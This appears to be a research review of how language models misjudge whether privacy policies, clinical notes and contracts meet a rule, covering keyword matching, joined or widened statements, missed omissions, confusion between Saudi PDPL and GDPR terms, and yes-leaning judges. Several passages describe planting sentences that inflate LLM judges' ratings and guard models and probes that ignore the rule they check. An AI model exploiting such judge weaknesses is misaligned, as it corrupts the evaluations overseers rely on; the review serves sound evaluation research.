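A strict reader answers yes to both sentences in the left column, and a pure word matcher answers yes to both in the top row. The word matcher therefore makes a permissive error on the top right sentence and a restrictive error on the bottom left one. A model that guesses from headings would agree with the strict reader on all four sentences, so detecting it would require adding empty headings, some with the requirement's words and some without, such as "Want to know what we have on you?". The guessing model would give credit for both kinds of heading, but a word matcher would give credit only for those that repeat the requirement's words.

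In the closest published experiment, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*) added one sentence to the start of search passages that both human judges and the model had rated non-relevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence states that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives, which answers the query without using its words. A second mentions "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping in text data, and a third repeats the query. A judge that rates passages by their meaning should raise its rating only for the first version.

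Yu and colleagues conclude that the ratings can be highly sensitive to surface wording. They also found a bias against short passages. Ratings tended to fall when another model summarised a passage without changing its meaning, and longer versions raised the ratings of passages that had scored low. Wording and length therefore caused errors in both directions, but permissive errors were more common overall. When the models judged unaltered passages as either relevant or non-relevant, they rated 19% to 45% of them too high and 2% to 11% too low.

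All four models in this experiment are small, with three to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). GPT-4o's resistance to planted queries suggests that larger models would do better. The task also has a looser standard than a legal one, since a passage can be useful to a searcher without stating anything a rule requires.

The soft phrases about complaints that the humans accepted and GPT-5 rejected in the Saudi study are natural examples of the bottom left case, a statement without the expected words. If the humans were right, dependence on the word "complaint" may have led GPT-5 to wrongly reject more policies there than empty headings led it to wrongly accept. GPT-5 also rejected most of the policies that offered access without a copy, even though their vocabulary was close to the question's subject. Keyword matching may explain the headings, but it does not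 explain well how GPT-5 read these policies in general.

Another way to test the explanation is to change the rule and leave the document alone. If verdicts depended on words shared by the rule and the document, deleting the rule would leave nothing to match and should change many verdicts. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested this with five open models on cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Deleting the rule changed about 5% of verdicts, substituting a rule from another area changed about 8%, and reversing the rule's obligations by turning "must" into "must not" changed about 7%.

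The four general-purpose models judged 90% to 92% of cases correctly when given the rule, and their accuracy differed by no more than four percentage points without it. They could apparently tell from most case descriptions alone whether someone had done something wrong. Neither matching words between the rule and the text nor reading the rule carefully can explain most of these verdicts.

Sadhu and colleagues got a different result when they ran the same test on contracts from *ContractNLI*, using the claim as the rule. The verdicts of the one model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, changed 32% of the time, averaged over the three alterations. One would expect more changes here, because judging whether a contract supports a claim requires knowing the claim. Not every verdict would change, though, since a contract that contradicts one claim will often fail to support another as well. The standard prompt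 also cut each rule off after 300 characters. If the decisive words came later, the model never saw them, and deleting the rest of the rule would have had little effect.

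## Joining scattered statements and widening narrow ones

A model can make a permissive error by drawing a conclusion that a policy's sentences don't support, even when it understands each sentence. In the Saudi study, GPT-5 sometimes joined statements from different sections into a declaration that neither contained. It also widened narrow statements, for example by treating a right to delete an account as a right to delete all personal data. Alashwali and Alhuzali call these errors overanalysis and generalization, and together they account for seven of the 20 permissive cases.

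Both inferences depend on a premise that the policy leaves out. Writing the premise down lets a reader check whether it is likely to be true and, more importantly under a strict standard, whether the text supplies it.

### Joining

When GPT-5 found a complaints mechanism by combining a mention of complaints with general contact details, its reasoning amounted to this:

1. The shop responds to complaints.
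2. Customers can contact the shop at a general address.
3. Customers can use that address to complain about how the shop handles their data. (unstated)
4. Therefore the policy gives customers a mechanism for such complaints.

The third step assumes that "complaints" includes complaints about personal data, although an online shop probably gets more complaints about late parcels. It also assumes that these complaints should go to the general address. Suppose a shop handles complaints about orders by chat, uses its general address for suppliers and journalists, and has no procedure for complaints about data. Both passages in its policy would be true but the conclusion would be false, so the passages don't entail the conclusion.

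The assumptions are still reasonable guesses about most shops. A reader who accepts whatever is most likely true, as the early entailment tests allowed, could defend GPT-5's answer.

A careful lawyer also combines passages, because few rules require a company to put everything in one sentence. Combining them is sound when the text itself supplies the link. For example, a policy might tell users to complain "using the details under Contact us", or its contact section might invite questions and objections about personal data. The sample wording in the official Saudi guideline makes the link in one sentence, telling users with concerns that they can file a complaint through the channels listed.

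The human readers also accepted statements joined from different places. In ten of the policies that granted a right to deletion, the only instruction for using it was to contact the shop. The readers counted this as a method, even though the address was in another section or in the page footer. That instruction directed users to the address, whereas in the complaints example GPT-5 had to make the connection itself.

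The answer also depends on how much the rule requires. The requirements that Alashwali and Alhuzali drew from the PDPL documents include a complaint mechanism, the name of the department that handles complaints, and a time frame for its response. They found a mechanism in 36 policies, but 24 of these named no department or officer and 32 gave no response time. A general address might count as a mechanism, but joining statements from across a policy cannot supply a deadline that none of them mentions.

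GPT-5 also made the opposite error. It rejected seven policies for their softer wording about complaints, even though their phrase about concerns led directly to an email address or similar channel. These policies connected the problem and the address more closely than the example it accepted. In one explanation, GPT-5 acknowledged a general contact email "for inquiries or concerns" but found no specific mechanism for complaints. Two joins and seven rejections are too few to be sure, but they don't suggest a consistent rule about when to combine passages.

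### Widening

A right to delete an account covers all personal data only if the account contains all the personal data the shop has on the customer. Often it doesn't, since a shop may keep invoices, delivery records and a marketing list elsewhere. Someone who checked out as a guest has no account to delete. A lawyer would accept the wider reading if the policy defined account data as all the data the shop holds on a user, or stated that closing an account erases all of that data.

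The inference works in the other direction, from a general statement to a specific one. A promise to delete all personal data on request covers account data and location data, because both are personal data. A model that answered "no" when asked about location data, because the policy mentions only "all personal data", would be making a restrictive error. A reader has to check whether the statement or the question is broader before deciding whether the statement answers the question.

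Other cases of widening in the Saudi study depend on less plausible assumptions. The retention period for comments would cover personal data in general only if the shop kept payment records for as long as product comments. In two other cases, GPT-5 accepted a way to object to and unsubscribe from marketing messages as a complaints mechanism, but a customer whose data the shop had leaked could not use an unsubscribe link to complain about the leak.

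A model can also ignore the period that a statement covers. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, which requires an organisation that outsources the processing of personal data to disclose the arrangement so that people can look it up at any time. In June 2020 an agency outsourced 170 million facial images to 24 companies, but it did not publish the details on its website until 20 October 2021. The model judged that the agency had complied, because it had disclosed the arrangement and people could easily check it.

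The judgement depends on the unstated assumption that anything public now has been public throughout. The information was not public for about 16 months, and the model's explanation cited the disclosure date. This example concerns an agency's conduct rather than the wording of a policy, but the mistake is of the same kind as the others. The model found that the agency had met part of the requirement and treated the whole requirement as met.

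Kim and colleagues try to prevent this by having a model translate each legal provision into computer code with a separate condition for every element, including access at any time. The system then turns the conditions into questions about the case, using four dimensions from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen: person, matter, time and place. In their notation, a norm p has a range V in each dimension d, and it is valid for a case ω if

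for every d, either V_d is unlimited or ω falls within V_d.

Widening means treating a limited range as unlimited. The policy about comments is limited in subject matter, and the agency's disclosure is limited in time. The formula also helps prevent excessive strictness, because a range can be unlimited. "You can request a copy of your data" mentions no time or place, and a checker that rejected it for this reason would be inventing limits.

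The system scored 3.1 to 12.3 points higher than competing methods on three legal frameworks, measured by F1. This score combines precision, the share of a system's positive findings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 falls with either kind of error, so a higher score doesn't show that the system made fewer permissive errors. The researchers chose the facial-image case as an illustration, so it can't show how often models overlook time limits.

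### Why a missing statement is hard to notice

When a policy lacks the required statement, no passage supports the correct answer. In Koreeda and Manning's contract task, "not mentioned" is the only answer that comes without evidence sentences. *PolicyLR* (Hooda, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a contradiction with the sentence "John's brother is 8 years old" and the claim that John has no siblings. That sentence is enough to show the contradiction, but a reader must read the whole text to conclude that it never mentions whether John has a sister.

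One good passage is therefore enough to justify a "yes", but justifying a "no" requires checking the whole document. A "no" is even harder to reach when the document contains a related passage, because the reader can cite it and has to infer only a little more to answer "yes". This fits the results on the relabelled contracts, where models given strict guidelines mistook neutral claims for entailed ones more often than the reverse.

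Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested in *AbsenceBench* whether models can notice missing text. They deleted about 10% of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes. Each model received both the original and the shortened version and had to list what was missing, which a simple program could do perfectly.

The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%, with 95.4% on numbers, 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on code changes. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter texts instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. On deletions, the same three scored 30.2% to 73.5% on poems and 29.0% to 35.7% on code.

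They suspected that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the pieces of text in its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, which raised the average scores considerably.

| Model | F1 with lines deleted | F1 with a marker in each gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
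| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |

The improvement is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader, human or machine. Adding markers to a privacy policy also requires already knowing what the policy lacks.

Newer models have largely solved the easier parts of the test. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on reproducing published evaluations, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. The first full run went badly on long inputs, and the researchers then improved the results by splitting the work into batches, checking the output and repeating some batches. On code changes, the model scored only 44.7% with the original prompt and 23.4% with a more generic one.

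The low scores on code came mainly from false reports of absence. With the original prompt, Claude found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. With the generic prompt, it listed 26. If a model checked policies this way, it would catch nearly every omission but also fail many policies that contained the required statement. On the same task, a model can both overlook missing text and report text as missing when it is present.

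Fu and colleagues deleted whole lines and gave the model the original, so they cautioned that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle omissions in general. An auditor checking a shop's published policy has no complete version to compare it with, only the rule, which specifies what the policy should convey but not the wording.

### Omissions in clinical notes

A closer test comes from medicine, where software now drafts doctors' notes from recordings of consultations and a second model may check the drafts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of notes with a single difference. In 293 pairs, one note omitted a fact established in the transcript, and in another 202, one note contained an added or altered fact. They tried eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model with reasoning switched off, and measured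 how often each scored the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half.

A judge that guessed would score 0.50. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the versions kept a similar gap when the researchers replaced the GPT model with a Google Gemini model. Lead author Sebastian Fox works at Composo, an AI evaluation company with an interest in the subject, but the researchers have released the notes, prompts and verdicts for others to check.

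In practice a judge sees one note at a time, without a correct twin. If passing a note with an omission counts as a permissive error and flagging a complete note as a restrictive one, the effect of asking about omissions looks like this:

| Instruction to the judge (yes/no answer, asked once) | Permissive errors, as a share of notes with an omission | Restrictive errors, as a share of complete notes |
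|---|---|---|
| Check that the transcript supports the note | 90% | 9% |
| Check this, and whether anything important is missing | 60% | 32% |

The longer instruction made the judge more likely to reject notes of both kinds but barely improved its ability to tell them apart. Counting only permissive errors would have made the instruction look successful.

Related text elsewhere in the note made omissions harder to detect. The best of the eight versions scored 0.69 when no trace of the fact remained, 0.61 when a fragment survived and 0.53 when the note stated the fact again under another heading. The last result is open to dispute, because if a doctor's conclusion still mentions a finding that is missing from the examination section, a reader could fairly say that the note records it. Fox and colleagues count this as an omission, but a judge that passes the note may be combining statements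 in a way that a lawyer would accept. The result for fragments is better evidence that related text misleads the judge.

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question with a list of facts to check. A model first extracted the important facts from the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked whether the note contained each one. On a held-out set of 131 omission pairs, this method averaged 0.79, while the best single-prompt judge scored 0.53 to 0.65 over three runs. Giving the single-prompt judge the same kind of list helped much less when it still returned one overall score.

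An overlong list of requirements can make a checker extremely strict. A version that flagged a note only when a critical fact was missing caught 40% of the critical omissions and flagged 3% of complete notes. When it also flagged notes for missing less important facts, it caught 59% of all omissions but flagged 36% of complete notes, because good notes routinely leave such facts out. A cruder method with about 62 facts per consultation flagged 99% of complete notes.

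Most privacy audits ask about one named requirement at a time, which is more like checking a single fact than asking "Is anything missing?" The near-chance scores on that open question probably make such audits look harder than they are. The scores are more relevant to someone who gives a model a whole policy and asks it to find the gaps.

Human reviewers may not share this weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is loose because the task and texts were different, but it suggests that people also miss many problems of both kinds.

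### Missing context and invented requirements

Models also overlook statements that are present, sometimes because they don't receive the whole document. Many systems first retrieve the passages that seem relevant to a question and show the model only those. If a policy states a right in one section and explains it in another, the system may retrieve only one of those sections. The model can then answer "no" because the passages it received don't meet the requirement, even though the full policy does.

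Hooda and colleagues built such a system in 2024, when open models were much weaker than today's. They wanted to capture facts spread over several paragraphs of a policy, such as how long a company keeps location data in European countries. For each simple claim, their system retrieved passages and a model judged whether they supported it. Because the system was meant to join some passages, a ban on combining them would defeat its purpose.

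The system reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88 when measured against the verdicts of ToS;DR, a volunteer project that annotates privacy policies. If these figures refer to claims that the policies support, for every 100 such claims the system missed 12 and wrongly accepted about nine others (88 / 0.91 − 88 ≈ 8.7), so restrictive errors were somewhat more common than permissive ones.

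Missing context could explain some of the 12 misses, but precision and recall don't measure how many. The model may have received the right passage and misjudged it, or the volunteers may have been more generous than the model. One way to find out would be to give the model the complete policy for each missed claim and count how many answers change. Most of the nine wrong acceptances need a different explanation, although a missing passage could contain an exception that cancels a right. GPT-5 received the full text of the Saudi policies, so incomplete retrieval can't explain its errors in either direction.

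A model can also be too strict because it adds to the rule. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write automatic tests for computer programs. The tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models had invented requirements that weren't in the task description. The same models did much better when they judged programs directly, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. The models wrote the tests in one attempt without extended reasoning, but adding reasoning didn't reliably solve the problem.

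In another experiment, Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to review the lists. The models noticed wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. An overlooked omission makes later grading too strict rather than too permissive, because a grader who relies on the list will reject the missing answer even though it is correct. A rubric for privacy policies could fail in the same way if it listed acceptable phrases for a right to a copy but left out a common one.

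## Reading one law's terms through another law

Half of GPT-5's permissive errors in the Saudi study depended on the meaning of a legal term as well as the policy's wording. GPT-5 sometimes counted a policy's right to "access" as a right to a copy, or its "right to object" as a complaints mechanism. Alashwali and Alhuzali attribute these errors to "misaligned contexts". They had read the policies with the PDPL in mind, while GPT-5's answers seemed to follow the GDPR.

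### Access, copies and objections in the two laws

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access includes the right to obtain "a copy of the personal data undergoing processing". A policy that grants European customers the right of access therefore promises them a copy, even if it never uses the word "copy".

The Saudi law lists accessing personal data and obtaining it as separate rights. Article 4 of MISA's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), the English text on the investment ministry's website, gives people five rights: to learn why and on what legal basis an organisation collects their data, to access the data, to request to obtain it "in a readable and clear format", to have it corrected, and to have it destroyed.

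*The Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023) separates the right to access personal data from the right to a copy of it. Under Article 5, a company can give people access on request or through a channel where they can see their data without asking. Under Article 6, people can request a copy, which the company must supply in a common electronic format, or on paper if they ask and it is feasible. A shop whose policy says that customers can view their data by logging in has declared the right of access but not the right to a copy. The Saudi General Authority for Statistics makes the same distinction in its online form, *Personal Data Rights Service*, where access and a copy are separate menu items.

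Article 21 of the GDPR gives people an explicit right to object to certain uses of their data. The PDPL's list of rights does not include one, though people can withdraw their consent and opt out of marketing. Simmons & Simmons' *Draft executive regulations to the Saudi Arabia data protection law* describes a right to object to automated decisions in an earlier version of the regulation, but the 2023 text does not list it among people's rights.

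The Saudi authorities do expect companies to deal with objections. In their non-binding guideline on privacy policies, they ask for a mechanism for filing "complaints and objections", including objections to processing. Alashwali and Alhuzali took the wording of their complaints question from this guideline.

Using the wrong definition can also make a reader too strict. The PDPL defines destruction to include any action that makes it impossible to identify the person concerned. A promise to anonymise a customer's data on request could therefore meet the deletion requirement, but a model that took "destruction" in its everyday sense would probably reject it.

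### How the terms become a yes

For the right to a copy, the reasoning that Alashwali and Alhuzali attribute to GPT-5 has one unstated step:

1. The policy grants a right of access.
2. A right of access includes a right to a copy. (unstated)
3. Therefore the policy informs users of their right to a copy.

The second step is true under the GDPR and false under the PDPL. It is a premise about the law, so an auditor can look it up, unlike a guess about how a particular shop handles its email.

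The GDPR explains the answers about objections less well, because it also distinguishes objecting from complaining. A person who objects asks a company to stop using their data in some way, while a person who complains asks a regulator to investigate. Someone who applied the GDPR's definitions correctly would not accept a right to object as a complaints mechanism.

The question's wording could also lead a model more directly to a mistaken "yes", without any knowledge of European law. The question asks about a mechanism for "complaints and objections related to their data rights and processing", and a policy with a right to object evidently deals with objections. A strict reader might still answer "no" if the policy didn't say how to object, since a right to object is not itself a mechanism for objecting.

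GDPR terms are common enough in Saudi policies for the problem to matter. Some of the policies had passages beginning with conditions such as "If you are located in the EEA and the UK", and three referred users with unresolved complaints to a foreign authority, such as the British data regulator. Shops may have copied these passages from a template, but they may also need them, because the GDPR applies to certain organisations based outside the European Union (HFW, *GDPR Compliance for Saudi Arabian Businesses*, 2025).

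A customer in Riyadh cannot use a right of access that is limited to Europeans, however "access" is defined. Alashwali and Alhuzali report that limits of this kind misled GPT-5 in some cases. In those cases the model may have interpreted the term correctly but missed the limit on who holds the right. That error would be closer to reading a narrow statement too broadly than to confusing two laws.

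### Imported meaning or missing definition

If GPT-5 applied the GDPR, it broke its instruction to use no outside knowledge. But the prompt named no law and gave no definitions, so the question may have been underspecified.

The instruction against outside knowledge does little to settle this, because it excluded Saudi law as well as European law. A model that followed it could not have used the PDPL's distinction between access and copies, and would have had to rely on the everyday meaning of the words. Being able to see something doesn't ordinarily mean receiving a copy of it, so such a model should usually have answered "no" to a policy that offered only access. But "portability" normally means that people can take their data elsewhere, which is hard to do without receiving it, so a "yes" is defensible under any law.

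The study's counts allow a rough test of whether GPT-5 equated access with a copy. If it did, it should have answered in much the same way for policies that offered either. The table rearranges the published figures to compare its answers for the two kinds of policy.

| What the policy offered, according to the human readers | GPT-5 yes | GPT-5 other | GPT-5 no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy (31 policies) | 13 | 12 | 6 |
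| Access only (19 policies) | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| Neither (41 policies) | 0 | 1 | 40 |

GPT-5 answered "yes" for 42% of the policies that promised a copy and 32% of those that offered only access, a difference that could easily be chance in such small groups. It answered "no" far more often for the access-only policies (68%) than for those that promised a copy (19%). A model that treated the two rights as the same would have had no reason to do this. Importing the GDPR's meaning can therefore explain the six "yes" answers for access-only policies, but GPT-5 can't have done so generally. Those six policies may have used more distinctly European wording than the other 13, but the paper doesn't compare them.

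For the six policies with a right to object, GPT-5 answered "yes" four times and "other" twice. It never answered "no", which is what one would expect if the word "objections" in the question prompted the answers. Alashwali and Alhuzali also report that GPT-5's reasoning showed it looking for a "right to object" as in the GDPR. This fits both explanations, since the term comes from European law and the question's wording encourages a search for it.

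Even a model that tried to apply Saudi law could have gone wrong, because Saudi documents and commentaries often use "access" for both the right of access and the right to a copy. Article 6 of the implementing regulation, which grants the right to a copy, is titled "Right to Request Access to Personal Data", and the official guideline uses a similar name. The legal information service DataGuidance describes the Saudi right of access as one that "also entails receiving a copy". Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, covers the two articles separately but under one heading, "Data Subject Access Rights".

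A model could also answer "yes" from an outdated or simplified account of Saudi law, without using the GDPR at all. SMEX's *En Comparaison PDPL KSA GDPR* (2022), written before Saudi Arabia amended the PDPL in 2023, says that the right of access includes a free copy. Alashwali and Alhuzali found that the official regulation had changed between April and August 2025, and that neither document had a date or version number, although the changes didn't affect their findings.

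This makes it doubtful that naming the PDPL in the prompt would be enough. A better test would ask GPT-5 the same question about each policy three times: with no law, with the GDPR's definition of access, and with the Saudi text of Articles 5 and 6. If GPT-5 had been using the European meaning by default, its answers to the first two versions would be similar, and many of its "yes" answers would change to "no" when it was given the Saudi text. If the answers barely changed between versions, GPT-5 would probably not be using the definitions at all. Alashwali and Alhuzali did not run this comparison.

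On the existing evidence, the missing definition better explains the answers about objections, while the six answers about access could have either cause. The missing context also caused errors in the other direction, such as GPT-5's rejection of the seven softly worded complaints procedures. A reader used to the GDPR might reject them too, because that law has led people to expect explicitly named rights.

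### Answering from memory

Using the wrong law is one way a model can answer from its training data instead of the text. McKenna and colleagues (2023) had found a more general version of this problem in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, which tested leading models of the time, including GPT-3.5, on entailment. The models were more likely to wrongly label a claim as entailed by a text if the claim had probably appeared in their training data, regardless of what was in the text.

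In a privacy audit, a model with this habit might answer that a policy grants a right because nearly all policies do. The habit could also cause restrictive errors, such as rejecting an unusual claim that the text supports. The models in that study are long out of date, and the result concerns claims about the world more than the definitions in a rule. Later experiments test the rule's influence directly by changing the rule while keeping the case the same.

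### Removing or changing the rule

When Sadhu and colleagues deleted, swapped or reversed the rules in *Verdict Without the Rule*, from October 2026, the effect differed from model to model. For a case d, a rule R and an altered rule R′, their measure is

change = 1 if V(d, R) ≠ V(d, R′), and 0 otherwise,

where V is the model's verdict. The average over all cases gives the share of changed verdicts.

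| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule reversed | Accuracy with the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% |

Across the three alterations combined, between 1% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. So few changes are less surprising when the rule is missing, because the question then has no proper answer and a model can do little more than guess from the case. A swapped rule should change more verdicts. Someone who mishandled medical records has probably not broken a rule about money laundering, so a careful reader who had answered "non-compliant" should often switch to "compliant".

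Reversing a rule is the most demanding test. If "must delete" becomes "must not delete", an organisation that deleted the data now breaks the rule instead of obeying it. Only 6% to 14% of the general-purpose models' verdicts changed after a reversal. One would expect far more to change, even though some should stay the same because the altered verb doesn't govern the conduct in question. The researchers caution that they measured only whether a verdict changed, not whether the altered rule required a different one.

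The prompt is part of the explanation. It cut each rule off after 300 characters and required a one-word answer, which left the model no room to work through the rule first. A second prompt included the whole rule and an instruction to quote the relevant clause, but did not significantly improve any model's accuracy.

The rule appeared to matter in a small number of cases. Sadhu and colleagues found that each general-purpose model judged between 94 and 187 of the 3,946 cases correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts on these cases, compared with 8% to 12% overall.

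That jump overstates how closely the models followed the rule. The researchers selected cases whose verdicts had already changed once, which favours borderline cases where almost any alteration might change the answer. They calculated that swaps would have changed 67% to 72% of these verdicts even if each model's answers before and after had been paired at random. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded its expected rate. Reversing the rule changed 33% to 52% of the verdicts in the group. The cases that needed the rule also differed between models, and only six appeared in all four models' groups.

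Llama Guard 3 had a different problem. It is a guard model, a classifier that screens messages for harmful content, and it answered "compliant" in 98.5% of cases with the original rules and 99.6% with altered ones. Two sets of answers this lopsided would rarely differ even if they had nothing to do with each other. If p and q are the shares of "compliant" answers before and after, the expected share of changed verdicts is

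p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.985 × 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.015 ≈ 1.9%.

The observed figure was 1.3%. If half the cases were compliant, as the researchers intended for most areas, the model's true positive rate would be over 99% and its true negative rate below 3%. This is an extreme permissive bias, but the task did not suit the model. Llama Guard 3 was trained to check messages against 14 fixed categories of harmful content, and the researchers replaced those categories with the regulatory rule. Such a classifier may label a factual account of a company breaking the law as safe. The study doesn't report permissive and restrictive errors separately for the other four models.

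Rules had more influence on verdicts about other material. On 887 questions from *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning tests, Llama 3.3 70B changed 25.5% of its verdicts. About two-thirds of the questions concerned privacy policies and the rest tax law. But the model was only 49.7% accurate with the original rule, so many of the changes could have replaced one guess with another. On *ContractNLI*, it changed 32% of its verdicts, which is better evidence that the rule affected them because the model judged 79% of those cases correctly. Checking a privacy policy for a stated right is more like that contract task than like judging a story about misconduct.

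All five models are open and fairly small by current standards, with the largest at 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much a leading model of 2026 would rely on the rule. The swaps also used rules from a randomly chosen area, so most replacements had little in common with the original. A model could detect that a rule about cryptocurrency doesn't belong and still fail to distinguish the Saudi right of access from the European one.

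### Compliance detectors

An earlier audit by the same team, from August 2026, looked at faster and cheaper checkers. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested guard models and activation probes, which judge a text from the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads. The team's own probe needs only ten labelled pairs of texts from a given source. It averages the internal activations for the compliant texts (a⁺) and for the violating ones (a⁻), then finds the direction from one average to the other:

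d = (a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖.

The score for a new text with activations a is a · d, and a higher score means the text looks more compliant.

In the audit, deleting, shuffling or substituting the rule did not change detection accuracy for any guard or probe. The researchers call this "rule blindness". In their example, a rule requires a company to delete data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. A guard correctly flags the violation, but it still flags the case when the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

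This is expected of some guards, because they have fixed categories and never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does receive it, and it identified the position of the governing clause correctly 91% to 95% of the time. Yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for a permissive counterpart. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that a verdict depends on the cited rule. The same applies when auditors ask a model for the relevant heading or passage, although a citation still helps a person check the answer.

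The most useful part of the audit is a test that crosses two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario reveals the answer alone. An invented example shows the principle:

| | The company deleted the data after 60 days | The company deleted the data after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Rule: keep for at least one year | Violates | Complies |

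A detector that always flags long storage gets two of the four cells right, the same as guessing. It makes a permissive error in the bottom left cell and a restrictive error in the bottom right. The fast detectors failed this kind of test, but step-by-step reasoning avoided the failure.

Most existing benchmarks can't reveal the problem. Sadhu and colleagues trained a simple model for each of seven public compliance benchmarks, using the words in each case but not the rule. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random compliant text above a random violating one, where 0.5 is guessing. The word-based model scored so high on four of the seven that those benchmarks could not show whether a detector was using the rule. It scored 0.957 on one of the four, *AIReg-Bench*, which contains expert judgements on the AI Act. A model could therefore do well on that benchmark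 by recognising what poor documentation looks like.

Another of the four was *OmniCompliance*, the source of the cases in the October experiments, where the word-based model scored 0.896. Its original cases include the outcome, such as the size of a fine. Removing that statement lowered the probe's average score only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the description also indicated the answer. This supports a less alarming explanation of the October results, that the models' verdicts seldom changed partly because the models seldom needed the rule to judge the cases.

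GPT-5's answers in the Saudi study appear to take the rule into account, since they required "a readable and clear format", which must have come from the question. Because GPT-5 followed the question's wording this closely, it might well have followed a definition of access if the prompt had included one.

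## Leaning towards yes or no whatever the text says

Llama Guard 3 answered "compliant" in nearly every case, whether or not it had the right rule. A model with a lean that strong will wrongly pass a text without any keyword, near miss or borrowed legal term to mislead it. Milder leans are harder to identify, because several habits lead to the same answer to an ordinary yes/no question. A model may

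- prefer the word "yes";
- agree with whatever claim the prompt puts to it, which survey researchers call acquiescence when people do it;
- apply a lenient standard, under which near misses pass.

Answer bias includes both a preference for a particular answer word and a habit of agreeing, because neither depends on the text. A lenient reader's judgement still depends on what the text says. For example, even a lenient reader would fail a policy that never mentions personal data.

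Rewording the question can distinguish between these habits. For example, a model judging the invented shop's policy, which offers access to data but no copy, might have just one of the habits, at full strength, and otherwise read strictly.

| Question about the right to a copy | Strict reader | Prefers "yes" | Agrees with the claim | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy state this right? | no | yes | yes | yes |
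| Does the policy leave this right out? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Do you disagree that the policy states this right? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Which is correct, "stated" or "not stated"? | not stated | not stated | not stated | stated |

Most audits ask only the question in the top row, where all three habits give the same wrong answer.

A model can also pass bad texts because it fails to see what is wrong with them. Someone who checks a long calculation and overlooks the mistake will approve it even if they have no leaning towards approval. A low true negative rate therefore does not by itself show that a model has any of the three habits.

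### Judges that pass too much

Some of the most lopsided results come from judging feedback on students' code. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid, and 14 models, from GPT-4 (2023) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), then judged it. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate).

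A preference for the word "yes" can't explain this pattern, because the judges chose between "valid" and "invalid". A tendency to agree with claims could explain it, because each piece of feedback claims that something is wrong with the program or could be better. The judges may also have overlooked errors in the feedback, since they had to work out what the student intended and what the code does. Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness", but they define it by the two rates and did not test what causes it.

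Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with a true negative rate of 53.5% and a true positive rate of 83.8%, the lowest of the 14. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, which makes a large difference to the raw errors. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would wrongly approve about 56 and wrongly reject 37. Gemini 2.5 Pro would wrongly approve about 35 and wrongly reject 150. It still missed nearly half of the bad feedback, yet anyone who used it to estimate the quality of the feedback would have got a figure that was too low. (Jain and colleagues also developed ways to correct such estimates.)

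Newer judges have shown a similar lean on a more even mix of good and bad cases. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents attempting tasks on computers and phones. The agents failed in 57% of the recordings. The researchers tested 27 models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. On 284 especially hard recordings, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

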